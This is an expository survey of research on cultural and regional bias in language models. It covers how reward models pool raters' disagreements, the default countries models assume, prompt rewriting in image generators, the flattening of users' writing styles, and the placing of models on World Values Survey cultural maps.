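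This differs from a majority vote. Suppose answer C recommends moving in with the wife's parents, and 55% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, while 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time. B beats A only 45% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 72.5%, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C in the comparisons, it would rank A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Here, if A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first again.

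### The same items judged in many countries

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) examines whose judgements existing labels match. Volunteers from 87 countries rated 300 items from each of two English data sets: Social Chemistry, which concerns how acceptable various actions are, and Dynahate, which concerns whether statements are hate speech. The researchers averaged each group's ratings of each item and correlated the averages with the original labels.

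| Where raters had lived longest | Ratings, acceptability | Correlation with Social Chemistry | Ratings, hate speech | Correlation with Dynahate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 4,025 | 0.70 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 154 | 0.47 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 387 | 0.40 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 234 | 0.39 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 65 | 0.39 |

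GPT-4 showed a similar pattern on acceptability, with correlations of 0.74 for both English-speaking and Confucian countries and 0.47 for both African-Islamic countries and Latin America. Santy and colleagues conclude that data sets and models skew Western, but "English-speaking" describes their results better, since Protestant Europe matched Dynahate hardly better than African-Islamic countries did. The original annotators were mostly American for Social Chemistry and British for Dynahate.

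Some of the gap is probably due to noise. English-speaking countries supplied about 13 ratings for each hate-speech item, while Latin America supplied about one for every five items. An average of many ratings is less noisy, so it usually correlates better with any standard.

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) avoided this imbalance by recruiting more than 500 people in each of eight world regions. Participants rated how offensive English social-media comments were, with at least three people from every region rating each comment. Agreement was low even within regions, at 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and only slightly lower between regions, at about 0.10. Region therefore made only a small difference to how much people agreed. The researchers had chosen many of the comments because earlier raters disagreed about them, which lowers all these figures.

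The votes did not divide neatly between Western and non-Western regions either. Davani and colleagues print three comments on which the regions' majority votes were most divided. The majorities in North America, western Europe and Oceania did not all agree on any of the three, though with as few as three voters per region, some of these majorities could be due to chance.

Even this study discarded some disagreement. The researchers removed anyone who failed one of five control questions, which used comments they considered undeniably inoffensive. They also left out the answer "I do not understand this message". People in North America, western Europe and Oceania gave that answer about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-influenced countries of East Asia. Native speakers probably understood the English comments at least as well as the other participants,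 so some of the others were probably guessing. Part of the regional difference may reflect how well people read English or how willing they were to admit confusion, rather than their values.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of research to chatbots in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 models and rate the answers. One Llama model fell seven places when the ranking included only people in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven places when it included only people in Africa. Rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people, so some of these changes may be noise.

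Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 Americans choose one model for the whole country. When all 100 were white, the population's average satisfaction was at least as high as with a representative panel, but non-white participants were worse off. No model was the first choice of more than 45% of the American sample when people compared up to four answers.

### The answers that raters never see

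*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, is PRISM's main successor. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose between answers that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 newer models answered the same requests in English, their answers favoured secular values and self-expression so strongly that they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

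In preference training, raters usually choose between answers that models have written. When Zhang and colleagues generated four answers in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. A rater who would prefer such an answer can't choose it if the set doesn't include one, however carefully the developer recruited her. Asking a single model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

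The researchers then tried to train models towards each of four kinds of values. Models fine-tuned on the usual answers hardly changed, while those fine-tuned on the more varied answers beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o made the choices in these experiments in place of human raters. The four kinds of values came from an existing survey, so they have the limits of any supplied list.

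### What training does to dialects, languages and opinions

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) measured the effects of post-training by comparing nine small open models from successive stages: pretraining, *supervised fine-tuning* on sample answers, and preference training.

In the dialect test, the models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and had to guess the secret word. Pretrained models were right about 5% to 8% of the time, whether the players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Fine-tuning one model raised its accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian, and the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference training afterwards had a much smaller effect.

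Other languages often benefited. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and never fell significantly. But on a second test, which required finding an answer in a passage, all four finished chat models got worse in Bengali. One of the fine-tuning collections was meant to be English but was about 13% other languages, which probably explains many of the gains. Only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali.

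On survey questions about world issues, post-training moved the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany, Australia or Brazil. The shifts were small. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion before post-training, and 3.5 points closer to American opinion than to Nigerian opinion afterwards.

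A bias in the reward model does not always reach the chatbot. Ryan and colleagues used one reward model to score answers to 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries closely matched a 2023 poll of Americans (a correlation of 0.85), but the language model trained with it kept the ranking of its pretrained version. Preference training probably included few such questions.

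Later studies disagree about which training stage matters most. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning generally sets a model's values and that preference training rarely changes them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different pretrained models kept different values even when the researchers controlled the source and amount of preference data. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training. These findings concern different kinds of bias, so all three may be right.

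The direction of change also varies. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), instruction tuning made Llama and Qwen models more likely to put a person's own preference above a cultural norm, but made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow the norm. This suggests that post-training doesn't always make a model more Western.

Human raters may not have caused the changes that Ryan and colleagues found, because three of the four finished models had learned from GPT-4's comparisons instead. AI raters can reduce disagreement further. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), nine models agreed with one another more than people did on nine of ten questions about hateful comments. But *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found almost no agreement beyond chance when AI judges rated the cultural sensitivity of answers about violence.

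### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to keep every annotator's rating. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compared ways of combining ratings before training. Keeping all the ratings lowered the model's toxicity score by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and using only unanimous ratings by 0.039. These figures measure toxicity, so they don't show whether any group got more of the answers it wanted.

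Developers can also recruit raters by group. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, cites research in which changing who was on a panel changed 14% of verdicts on toxicity. Members of a community are the obvious raters for posts about it. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders sometimes missed harm that members saw, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did. A model trained on the ratings of well-meaning outsiders could therefore remove posts that the community considers harmless.

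Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range indicates disagreement. In the wedding example, the model could show that answer A divides people. It couldn't show whether those who reject A also want different advice about money or children, because it doesn't follow the same rater from one question to the next, as *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) explains.

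Another option is a separate reward model for each country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes models built for seven countries from PRISM's data. A general reward model predicted local raters' choices 58.6% of the time on average. Further training on each country's comparisons raised this to 62.1%, and the paper's method raised it to 63.4%. The method's largest gain over this ordinary local training was almost 7 points, in Mexico. In South Africa, ordinary local training made the predictions slightly worse.

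The method concentrates on comparisons where local raters disagree with the general model, but it gives less weight to strong disagreements, which are more likely to be mistakes. In the wedding example, the general model scores A 1.05 higher than B, so at the formula's simplest setting a rater who chose B would count about a third as much as one who chose A. This protects against careless raters, but it also treats the general model's preferences as the standard of what is plausible, so the more a culture's preference differs from them, the more the method discounts it.

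Training a separate model for each country also risks stereotyping. If the 80/20 split in the example exists within a single country, a national reward model repeats the pooling error on a smaller scale. Davani and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen often, because raters within a region agreed so little. When they grouped raters by moral values instead, one group was more distinctive than any region, but others were less so. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning for particular countries redistributed bias instead of removing it, with larger side effects for cultures further from the target.

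A more practical objection is that ten raters per comparison cost about ten times as much as one, and Zhang and colleagues paid theirs between $28 and $90 an hour. As a cheaper substitute, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, turned the answers to an international values survey into about 500,000 artificial comparisons for 20 countries. Training on these reduced the mismatch with a country's survey answers by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives, and evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan found the resulting answers more representative of their national values. However, the comparisons can only cover values included in the survey.

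Some disagreement is error, and preserving it would make a model worse. If a fifth of raters prefer an answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the developer should overrule them. For matters of taste or custom, a developer can show raters the same pair of answers again a week later, because they should usually repeat a preference but not a slip. It also helps to ask raters for their reasons, as Zhang and colleagues did for 44% of the comparisons in their data set. A rater who explains that the husband's mother would otherwise live alone has a preference, while one who thought that answer B recommended a flat has misread it.

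## What models assume when no culture is named

Researchers measure a model's default, meaning what it assumes when nobody names a culture, in three steps:

1. They write prompts that name no country or culture.
2. They attribute each output to a culture, for example from a place it mentions or a fact that holds only there.
3. They compare each culture's share of the outputs with a *baseline*, the share they would expect from an unbiased model.

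### The choice of baseline

How strongly models seem to favour a culture often depends on the baseline. In *DiSCo* (2026), six models chose between answers associated with 12 cultures, with no information about the user. They chose British answers 18.2% of the time and American ones 17.0%. Equal shares would be 8.3% each, so by that standard the models favour both countries about equally. But the United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so the preference for Britain would look much stronger against a baseline weighted by population.

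Expecting a model to name each country equally often makes most sense when every country is an equally correct answer. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (2024) gave models statements of general knowledge that are true everywhere and asked which country each one probably described. The models chose the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya. Some models replied that the statement could apply anywhere, which was the best answer, but the researchers didn't count such replies as valid.

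People's own answers can also serve as the baseline. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people and models picked a successful country to write about. People picked Asian countries 47% of the time, and the models did so between 57% and 100% of the time. Asia has almost 60% of the world's population, so the model at 57% favours Asia relative to people's choices but not relative to population. In another task, 56% of people advised a Spanish speaker to learn English next, but no model did. A Western or English-speaking default doesn't explain either result.

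### Japan and the United States

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, ran the largest test of this kind. They wrote 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, such as traditional dances and the values that shape family life, and translated them into 23 other languages, for a total of 31,680 questions. Each prompt told the model to choose a place itself and answer briefly. Eight models answered, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek from 2024 and 2025. Another model then listed the countries in each answer, with 98% accuracy on a sample the researchers checked.

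The models mostly chose countries where the language of the prompt is official. These made up 66% of the answers on average, from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese. Among other countries, five models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and Gemini mentioned both equally. Excluding Japanese, Japan came ahead of the United States in 12 languages and behind it in 11. The order also varied by subject, with the United States leading on geography and the economy and Japan falling to third or fourth place on politics and history.

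The English answers again show how much the results depend on the baseline. In 10,560 English answers, the eight models mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times. An answer could mention several countries, so the figures in the first row below are not exact shares.

| Per 100 answers in English | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions by the models | 19 | 27 |
| Expected if every country had an equal share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
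| Expected from world population | 4 | 1.5 |
| Expected from where English speakers live | about 20 | very few |

The models mention the United States far more often than expected under the first two baselines. They mention it about as often as expected under the third, since roughly a fifth of the world's 1.5 billion English speakers live there. No baseline in the table explains how often they mention Japan.

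The instruction to choose a place may explain part of this result. Someone who has to pick a country to illustrate traditional dance will probably look for a vivid example, such as Japan, but wouldn't assume that a stranger asking about bus fares lives there. The study therefore measures which places models choose as examples, and these may differ from the places they assume by default.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also looked for when in training the preference appears, using smaller open models and only English questions. They measured how evenly the mentions were spread over countries, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. The spread was less even after post-training in 11 of 12 comparisons. For the largest Olmo model, the score fell from 0.77 after pretraining to 0.65 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 0.71. Most of the finished models named more countries than their pretrained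 versions did, but they mentioned Japan and the United States more often.

This points to fine-tuning data as a cause. But a pretrained model only continues a text, while a fine-tuned one responds to it, and the researchers acknowledge that this difference alone could affect the results. *CulTrace* (2025) reports that a Llama model's activations default to Japan and a Gemma model's to the United States, so the preference isn't limited to the examples a model gives in its answers.

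### Silent assumptions

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. The questions were translated into 12 languages and paired with the correct answers for 49 places. The 32 models tested were given only the question, so they had to assume a country.

The baseline accounts for questions where the American answer is also correct locally. A model that answers "21" to the Indonesian question about the drinking age may be defaulting to the United States, but 21 is also correct for Indonesia. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer would be correct for 26% of the questions. The models included the American answer in 50% of their responses on average. The excess over the baseline ranged from almost nothing for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points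 for Grok 4.

Most of these responses didn't replace the local answer with the American one. In 17.5% of all responses, the model gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one. In 6.5%, it gave only American facts, such as the date the US Constitution was signed in reply to a question in French about the signing of "the constitution". In another 8.7%, it gave the American answer when several answers were valid. For instance, it answered a question in Spanish with "911", which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain.

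Post-training increased the overrepresentation of the United States, apparently because it trained models to list more answers. The more a model's lists grew, the more often they included the United States (a correlation of 0.95). Longer lists also made the models fairer between countries that share a language, because they left fewer of those countries out.

However, the test counted only American answers and answers valid where the language is spoken, so it can't show whether models also default to a third country, such as Japan. One response to a Korean question about phone codes listed Korea, the United States and Japan, but the scoring had no way to count Japan as an intrusion.

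Instructions also change how firm a default looks. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that the language of a prompt predicted which country's institutions a chatbot assumed. The models often covered several countries or answered in general terms when they were free to, but they committed to one country more often when they had to give a single answer. An audit that demands one answer can therefore make a model look biased when it would otherwise have given a reasonably cautious answer.

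### Popular countries or Western ones

Tests with images give similar results. In *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025) showed six models 100 photographs from each of 211 countries and territories and asked where each was taken. With equal numbers of photographs from each place, an accurate model would name each one equally often. All six models guessed the United States, India and Brazil too often, and they frequently placed pictures from Africa and rural South America in India.

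Accuracy didn't divide the West from the rest either:

| Region | Naming the country freely | Choosing from five random countries |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1% | 85.5% |
| East Asia | 43.6% | 83.8% |
| North America | 41.9% | 80.2% |
| Western Europe | 30.9% | 77.5% |
| Central Africa | 11.8% | 68.2% |
| Central America | 11.1% | 68.0% |

A model that outputs "India" too often will get most Indian pictures right, so part of South Asia's high score may come from the bias. The second column shows that the models could recognise many places they seldom named unprompted. Central America trails North America by about 31 points in the first column and 12 in the second.

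Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that the favoured countries supply more of the training pictures or are visually more distinctive, but they didn't measure either. The first explanation fits the United States better than Brazil, because South American pictures were rare in the English-captioned collections that Basu and colleagues examined. The models Kadiyala and colleagues studied may have been trained on other collections, though.

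"A bias towards the United States and a few other prominent countries" describes Mor-Lan and colleagues' results better than "Western bias", which would lead models to favour New Zealand and Belgium over Japan and India. They found that, among countries sharing a language, the larger ones tend to come up more than they should (a correlation of 0.64 with the logarithm of population). Australia and New Zealand were under-represented in English, as were Haiti and Mali in French and Honduras and Bolivia in Spanish.

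That doesn't rule out the Western explanation. Spain and France were over-represented even though Mexico and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have more people. To separate the two explanations, researchers could pair Western and non-Western countries that appear equally often in training text and check whether the Western one still comes up more often. Counting countries also doesn't show whose view of them a model has learned, since a model could choose Japan in every answer and still describe it only as foreign visitors do.

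A country's large population doesn't justify treating it as the default. A Spaniard who asks how to call an ambulance gets the wrong number whether the model assumes the United States or the most populous Spanish-speaking country.

### Changing only the name

A *substitution test* changes one name in a sentence and keeps the rest the same. If the model's response changes, the name must be the cause. In one version, the researcher leaves a gap in the sentence and compares the probabilities the model assigns to different names that could fill it. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023), by Naous, Ryan and colleagues, applied this idea to Arabic. The title refers to the kind of mistake it looks for, such as a model predicting beer in a sentence about going for a drink after evening prayers. The study found a strong Western bias, though in models much weaker than those of 2026. It has the advantage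 of not having to assume how often each culture should appear, because the context determines what fits.

In the other version, the researcher swaps names and checks whether the model's judgement changes. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) did this with countries, companies and politicians in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, and collected 1.9 billion results from 16 open models. One of their test sentences describes a country whose funding claims collapsed when its partners tried to verify them. The correct label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

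For each sentence, they turned the model's probabilities for the possible labels into a score, *s*, that is higher when the model judges the country more favourably. They then compared it with the average score, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, for all the countries in the same sentence:

δ = (s − μ) / σ

A country's bias score is its average δ over about 1,000 sentences per task. A score of zero means the model treats the country like the average country. Western industrialised countries scored 0.28 on average and the Global South −0.05. Sweden had the highest score, 0.62, followed by Denmark, Norway, Switzerland and Finland. North Korea had the lowest, −1.26.

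Prominence can't explain this order, since Russia is much more prominent than Finland but scored −0.54. The models seem to have learned reputations, which favour rich countries at peace. A country can therefore be a frequent default and still score poorly. The scores were closer to zero in Chinese and Russian than in English, but they favoured the same kinds of country, and China scored lower in Chinese than in English.

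Post-training reduced the bias in this study but increased the American excess in Mor-Lan and colleagues' test. The results are compatible because a model can become less biased at labeling sentences and still add American facts to its answers.

Substitution has its own weakness, because changing a country's name changes more than the culture. If a model rates a country as less resilient when Syria replaces Sweden, the lower rating may reflect the war in Syria rather than prejudice. Elbouanani and colleagues wrote their sentences so that such facts should make no difference, but they accept that their scores may still mix stereotypes with facts. Comparing Western and non-Western countries of similar wealth and stability would show how much of the gap in ratings is cultural.

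### The hidden step in image generators

The tests so far treat each system as a single model, but many commercial image generators consist of at least two. A language model first rewrites the user's request, usually adding detail, and an image model then draws the rewritten version. Users typically can't turn off the rewriting or see the rewritten request.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines prompt revision in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image 1.5. Its test set, WORLDVIEW, starts from 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room". Each request appears once in English with no place named, and once for each of 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian.

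The researchers first measured how much naming a place changed the rewritten request. They used software to turn each rewritten request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the difference between the versions with and without a place, with zero meaning no difference. Naming the United States changed the text least in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom. Naming Finland, with requests in Finnish, changed it most, by up to 0.47, and naming Middle Eastern and North African places changed it almost as much.

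The American and British requests were in English, as were the requests that named no place, so translation might explain some of this. It can't explain all of it, because Germany came third, ahead of Australia and India, whose requests were also in English.

A large change can be appropriate, since a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago, so Urman and colleagues also looked for words that the systems added for one place regardless of the subject. This was most common for Switzerland and the Nordic countries, where 77% to 96% of the rewritten requests, including ones about politics or advertising, contained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet". The systems added pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, and sombreros and cacti for Mexico.

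This flattening is worst for rich European countries, so it doesn't simply divide the West from the rest. The United States and Romania both had some of the lowest scores, but only the United States combined little flattening with the smallest change from the unspecified request.

To test whether the rewriting affects the pictures, the researchers gave the original and rewritten versions of requests for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India to two open image models that do no rewriting. Another model described the pictures. Only the rewritten requests made kangaroos and the outback distinctive of Australia, and cobblestones and pubs distinctive of the United Kingdom. For India, the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original requests, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

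Each image model was the same in both conditions, so the rewriting must have caused the difference. But rewriting isn't the only cause of stereotypes. In the three commercial systems, only 33% to 46% of the distinctive terms in descriptions of the pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten text. The main experiment covered only four places and one system's rewriting, although a smaller experiment on Switzerland gave similar results.

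Auditing the image model alone would have missed the kangaroos, and its developers could have retrained it at great expense without removing them. Researchers who looked only at the finished pictures would have found the kangaroos but blamed the wrong part of the system. They need to test the product as people use it and also see what passes between its parts, which depends on the company giving them access. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image generator, but xAI withdrew access to the rewritten requests.

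The same applies to chatbots, which may receive hidden instructions, search results or the user's location along with a question. A developer could use one line of instructions to give the same model an American default in one product and an Indian default in another. Most tests in this section query the model directly, so they can't detect defaults set this way.

### Trees without roots

A model's defaults can also include assumptions about what exists and where one thing ends and another begins. In *Ontologies in Design* (2025), Haghighi, Landay and colleagues call such assumptions an *ontology*. They asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree in four ways: plainly, as someone from Iran, in Persian, and after stating that everything in the world is connected. Mentioning Iran changed the style, but they found the tree "eerily similar" to the plain one, with symmetrical branches on an isolated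 trunk and no visible roots. Roots appeared only after they stated that everything is connected.

Haghighi and colleagues examine whether a model treats a tree as a separate object or as part of a network that includes its roots, fungi and neighbouring trees. GPT-4o treated it as a separate object until the request mentioned connection. This is an implicit category, and looking for one differs from checking for missing countries, which would involve testing whether the model can draw an Iranian landscape. Haghighi and colleagues conclude from a related exercise with four older chatbots that other ways of seeing things are present in the training data but stay hidden, so adding more varied data may not be enough.

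The rootless tree is less clearly Western. Roots are underground, so photographs taken anywhere seldom show them. A baseline for how people draw trees is missing. If researchers asked people in Iran, Ghana and Canada to draw a tree and most drawings had no roots, the model's default would be a common human one. Haghighi and colleagues describe their exercise as a kind of thought experiment and don't present it as representative.

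Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, tested how a model understands abstract ideas by having a Gemini 3 model complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for time, death, success, family and freedom. The model completed each sentence 20 times for each of five countries (the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil) and 20 times with no country named, producing 600 metaphors, all in English. The researchers then measured whether the metaphors produced with no country named were closer in meaning to the American ones than to those for each of the other countries.

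In six of the 20 comparisons, the metaphors produced with no culture named were significantly closer to the American ones. In two they were closer to another country's, and in 12 there was no significant difference. The clearest case was death, for which they were closer to the American metaphors than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. Chang and colleagues call this pattern Western defaultism, but it is partial, and the metaphors were not significantly closer to the American ones than to the Japanese ones for any idea.

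Naming a country often made the model's metaphors less inventive. For death in India, 17 of the 20 metaphors involved a clay pot that breaks, so that the air inside rejoins the sky. This is a real image from Hindu philosophy, but few Indians would use it so often. When no country was named, the metaphors were more varied and seldom used any country's symbols. The lack of national symbols may also explain why these metaphors were closer to the American ones, if the American ones had fewer such symbols than the Indian ones.

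Studies this small can show that an assumption exists and persists after an obvious change to the prompt. That is useful because researchers have to notice an assumption before they can test for it. But small studies can't show how common the assumption is, whether other models share it or where it came from. To find out, researchers would need to test many objects and ideas on several models, and collect drawings and metaphors from people in each country.

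### Effects on people's writing

A model's defaults can also end up in its users' writing. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about culturally specific subjects, with and without suggestions from a model. In an illustration from the paper, a person starts to write about a favourite celebrity and the software proposes Sylvester Stallone. With suggestions, Indian participants moved towards Western styles, both in what they mentioned and in how they described it. The suggestions also saved American participants more effort than Indian participants. Because the researchers controlled who saw suggestions and when, the results are evidence that the suggestions caused the shift.

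When models rewrite a text, they can remove features of the writer's own variety of English. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, collected texts with expressions typical of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, such as "kindly do the needful". They asked five small open models to make the texts more professional and grammatically correct. The models removed 53.1% of the expressions overall, including 71.5% of those that convey politeness or social position, 56.3% of the grammatical ones and 37.1% of the distinctive words. The paper's headline figure of about 10% seems to include many texts that had no such expressions.

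Asking the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice reduced the losses by 29%. But no speakers of these varieties judged the results, and some might have wanted the changes, since the request was for more professional text. The study also didn't track American expressions. If the models would delete "touch base" as readily as "do the needful", they are imposing a formal style on everyone, and the bias is in which expressions count as formal.

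The wider trend is harder to attribute to AI. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that the complexity of online writing varied less after ChatGPT's launch, and that texts rewritten by language models became more alike in style but kept their meaning. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) used papers from further back to test how well software could identify an academic author's native language from their English. The software's scores fell by 10 to 12 points over the whole period, but most of the fall came before chatbots, around the time neural machine translation arrived in 2016. The later fall was too small to be statistically significant, and Chinese authors remained as easy to identify as before or became easier, possibly because they use different AI tools.

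## Placing models on human value surveys, and whether the result can be trusted

To look for a lean in values, researchers give a model a questionnaire that people around the world have already answered. The method has four steps:

1. They put the survey's questions to the model, usually telling it to reply with only a number or an option.
2. They repeat each question, often with different introductions, and average the answers.
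3. They calculate each country's average answers from the survey data.
4. They measure which countries' averages are closest to the model's.

Most of these studies use the World Values Survey, which began in 1981. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), it has completed seven waves of nationally representative surveys in more than 100 countries, on subjects such as religion, family, politics and work.

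### A map of values

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed such answers into a "cultural map" with two axes. The map uses ten questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the country's aims, and the qualities children should learn at home.

*Principal component analysis* reduces each country's ten averages to two coordinates. The first is the weighted sum of the averages that varies most between countries, and the second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The horizontal axis runs from *survival* values, which put economic and physical security first, to *self-expression* values, such as tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The vertical axis runs from *traditional* values, which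 emphasise religion, family and authority, to *secular* ones.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five OpenAI models on this map with 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and furthest from Jordan (4.10). All five models leaned towards self-expression. They varied much more on the other axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average, so the models consistently resembled the West only on the self-expression axis.

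The researchers had told the models to answer as "an average human being" or something similar. The average human being doesn't share the average Finn's values, so GPT-4o's answers were a poor estimate of what people in general believe. When the prompt named a country of birth and residence, GPT-4o's average distance from the real answers fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance for Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance for Finland rose to 2.43, which means GPT-4o matched Finns better by default than when it was told to answer as one.

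### Resemblance and distance from the United States

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) used far more of the survey. It compared an OpenAI model with 94,278 people in 65 countries on 262 variables, sampling 1,000 answers to each question from the model. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest.

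The researchers then calculated how strongly the model's answers correlated with each country's average answers, and compared the results with an existing measure of the country's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 countries with data, the two measures had a correlation of −0.70, so the model tended to resemble a country less the further its culture was from that of the United States.

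Wealth predicts the resemblance at least as well. The resemblance had a correlation of 0.85 with both output per person (on a logarithmic scale) and the United Nations' Human Development Index. As with the photographs of rich and poor homes, the study can't separate a bias towards the West from a bias towards rich countries. The populations whose answers were closest to the model's were mostly Western, but some patterns in its answers were unlike those of any human population.

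Atari and colleagues also tested how the model groups things, which bears more directly on categories. In the *triad test*, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and pick the two most closely related. Psychologists call thinking *analytic* when it groups things by abstract category (hair with beard) and *holistic* when it groups things that people use together (hair with shampoo). WEIRD people tend to make more analytic pairs than others do. On 20 triads, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland, out of 31 populations.

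Almost all the human answers came from users of one research website, who may not be typical of their countries. The scoring also has only two categories. Someone who paired hair with beard because a barber cuts both would count as analytic, even though their reason is a relationship between things.

In a third test, the researchers asked the model to list ten ways "an average person" might complete the sentence "I am ...". It listed mainly personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do, whereas people in many other societies mention more family ties and social roles.

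### How much of an answer is noise

A model may answer the same question differently on another day or after a slightly different introduction. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured this for 12 models on the map's ten questions, using 88 countries for comparison. For each model and question, they calculated three standard deviations:

- σ(seed) is the spread of ten answers to exactly the same prompt, which differ only through random sampling.
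- σ(prompt) is the spread of answers after 30 introductions, made up of ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person", in each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative).
- σ(culture) is the spread of the 12 models' average answers to the question.

They combined these into a *noise-to-signal ratio*:

ratio = (σ(seed) + σ(prompt)) / σ(culture)

On the happiness question, which has a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4o had a σ(seed) of 0.32 and a σ(prompt) of 0.38, while σ(culture) was 0.59. The ratio (0.32 + 0.38) / 0.59 = 1.19 is above 1, so the noise in GPT-4o's answers was larger than the typical difference between models.

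Three of the 120 combinations of model and question had too few usable answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the other 117. The highest ratio was 5.56, for the Arabic-language model AceGPT on abortion. The table shows results for six of the models, with positions from the neutral introductions.

| Model | Self-expression axis | Secular axis | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
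| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

Claude's noise is probably higher than reported, because the researchers couldn't vary its random sampling and recorded the noise from it as zero. Steady answers also don't guarantee a meaningful position. Qwen2.5-3B passed on every question, but its position was so secular that it didn't fit on the plot.

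The general lean towards self-expression replicated. All ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map were in its self-expression half, and their average was close to the position Tao and colleagues had found. That half also includes Uruguay, so it isn't the same as the West.

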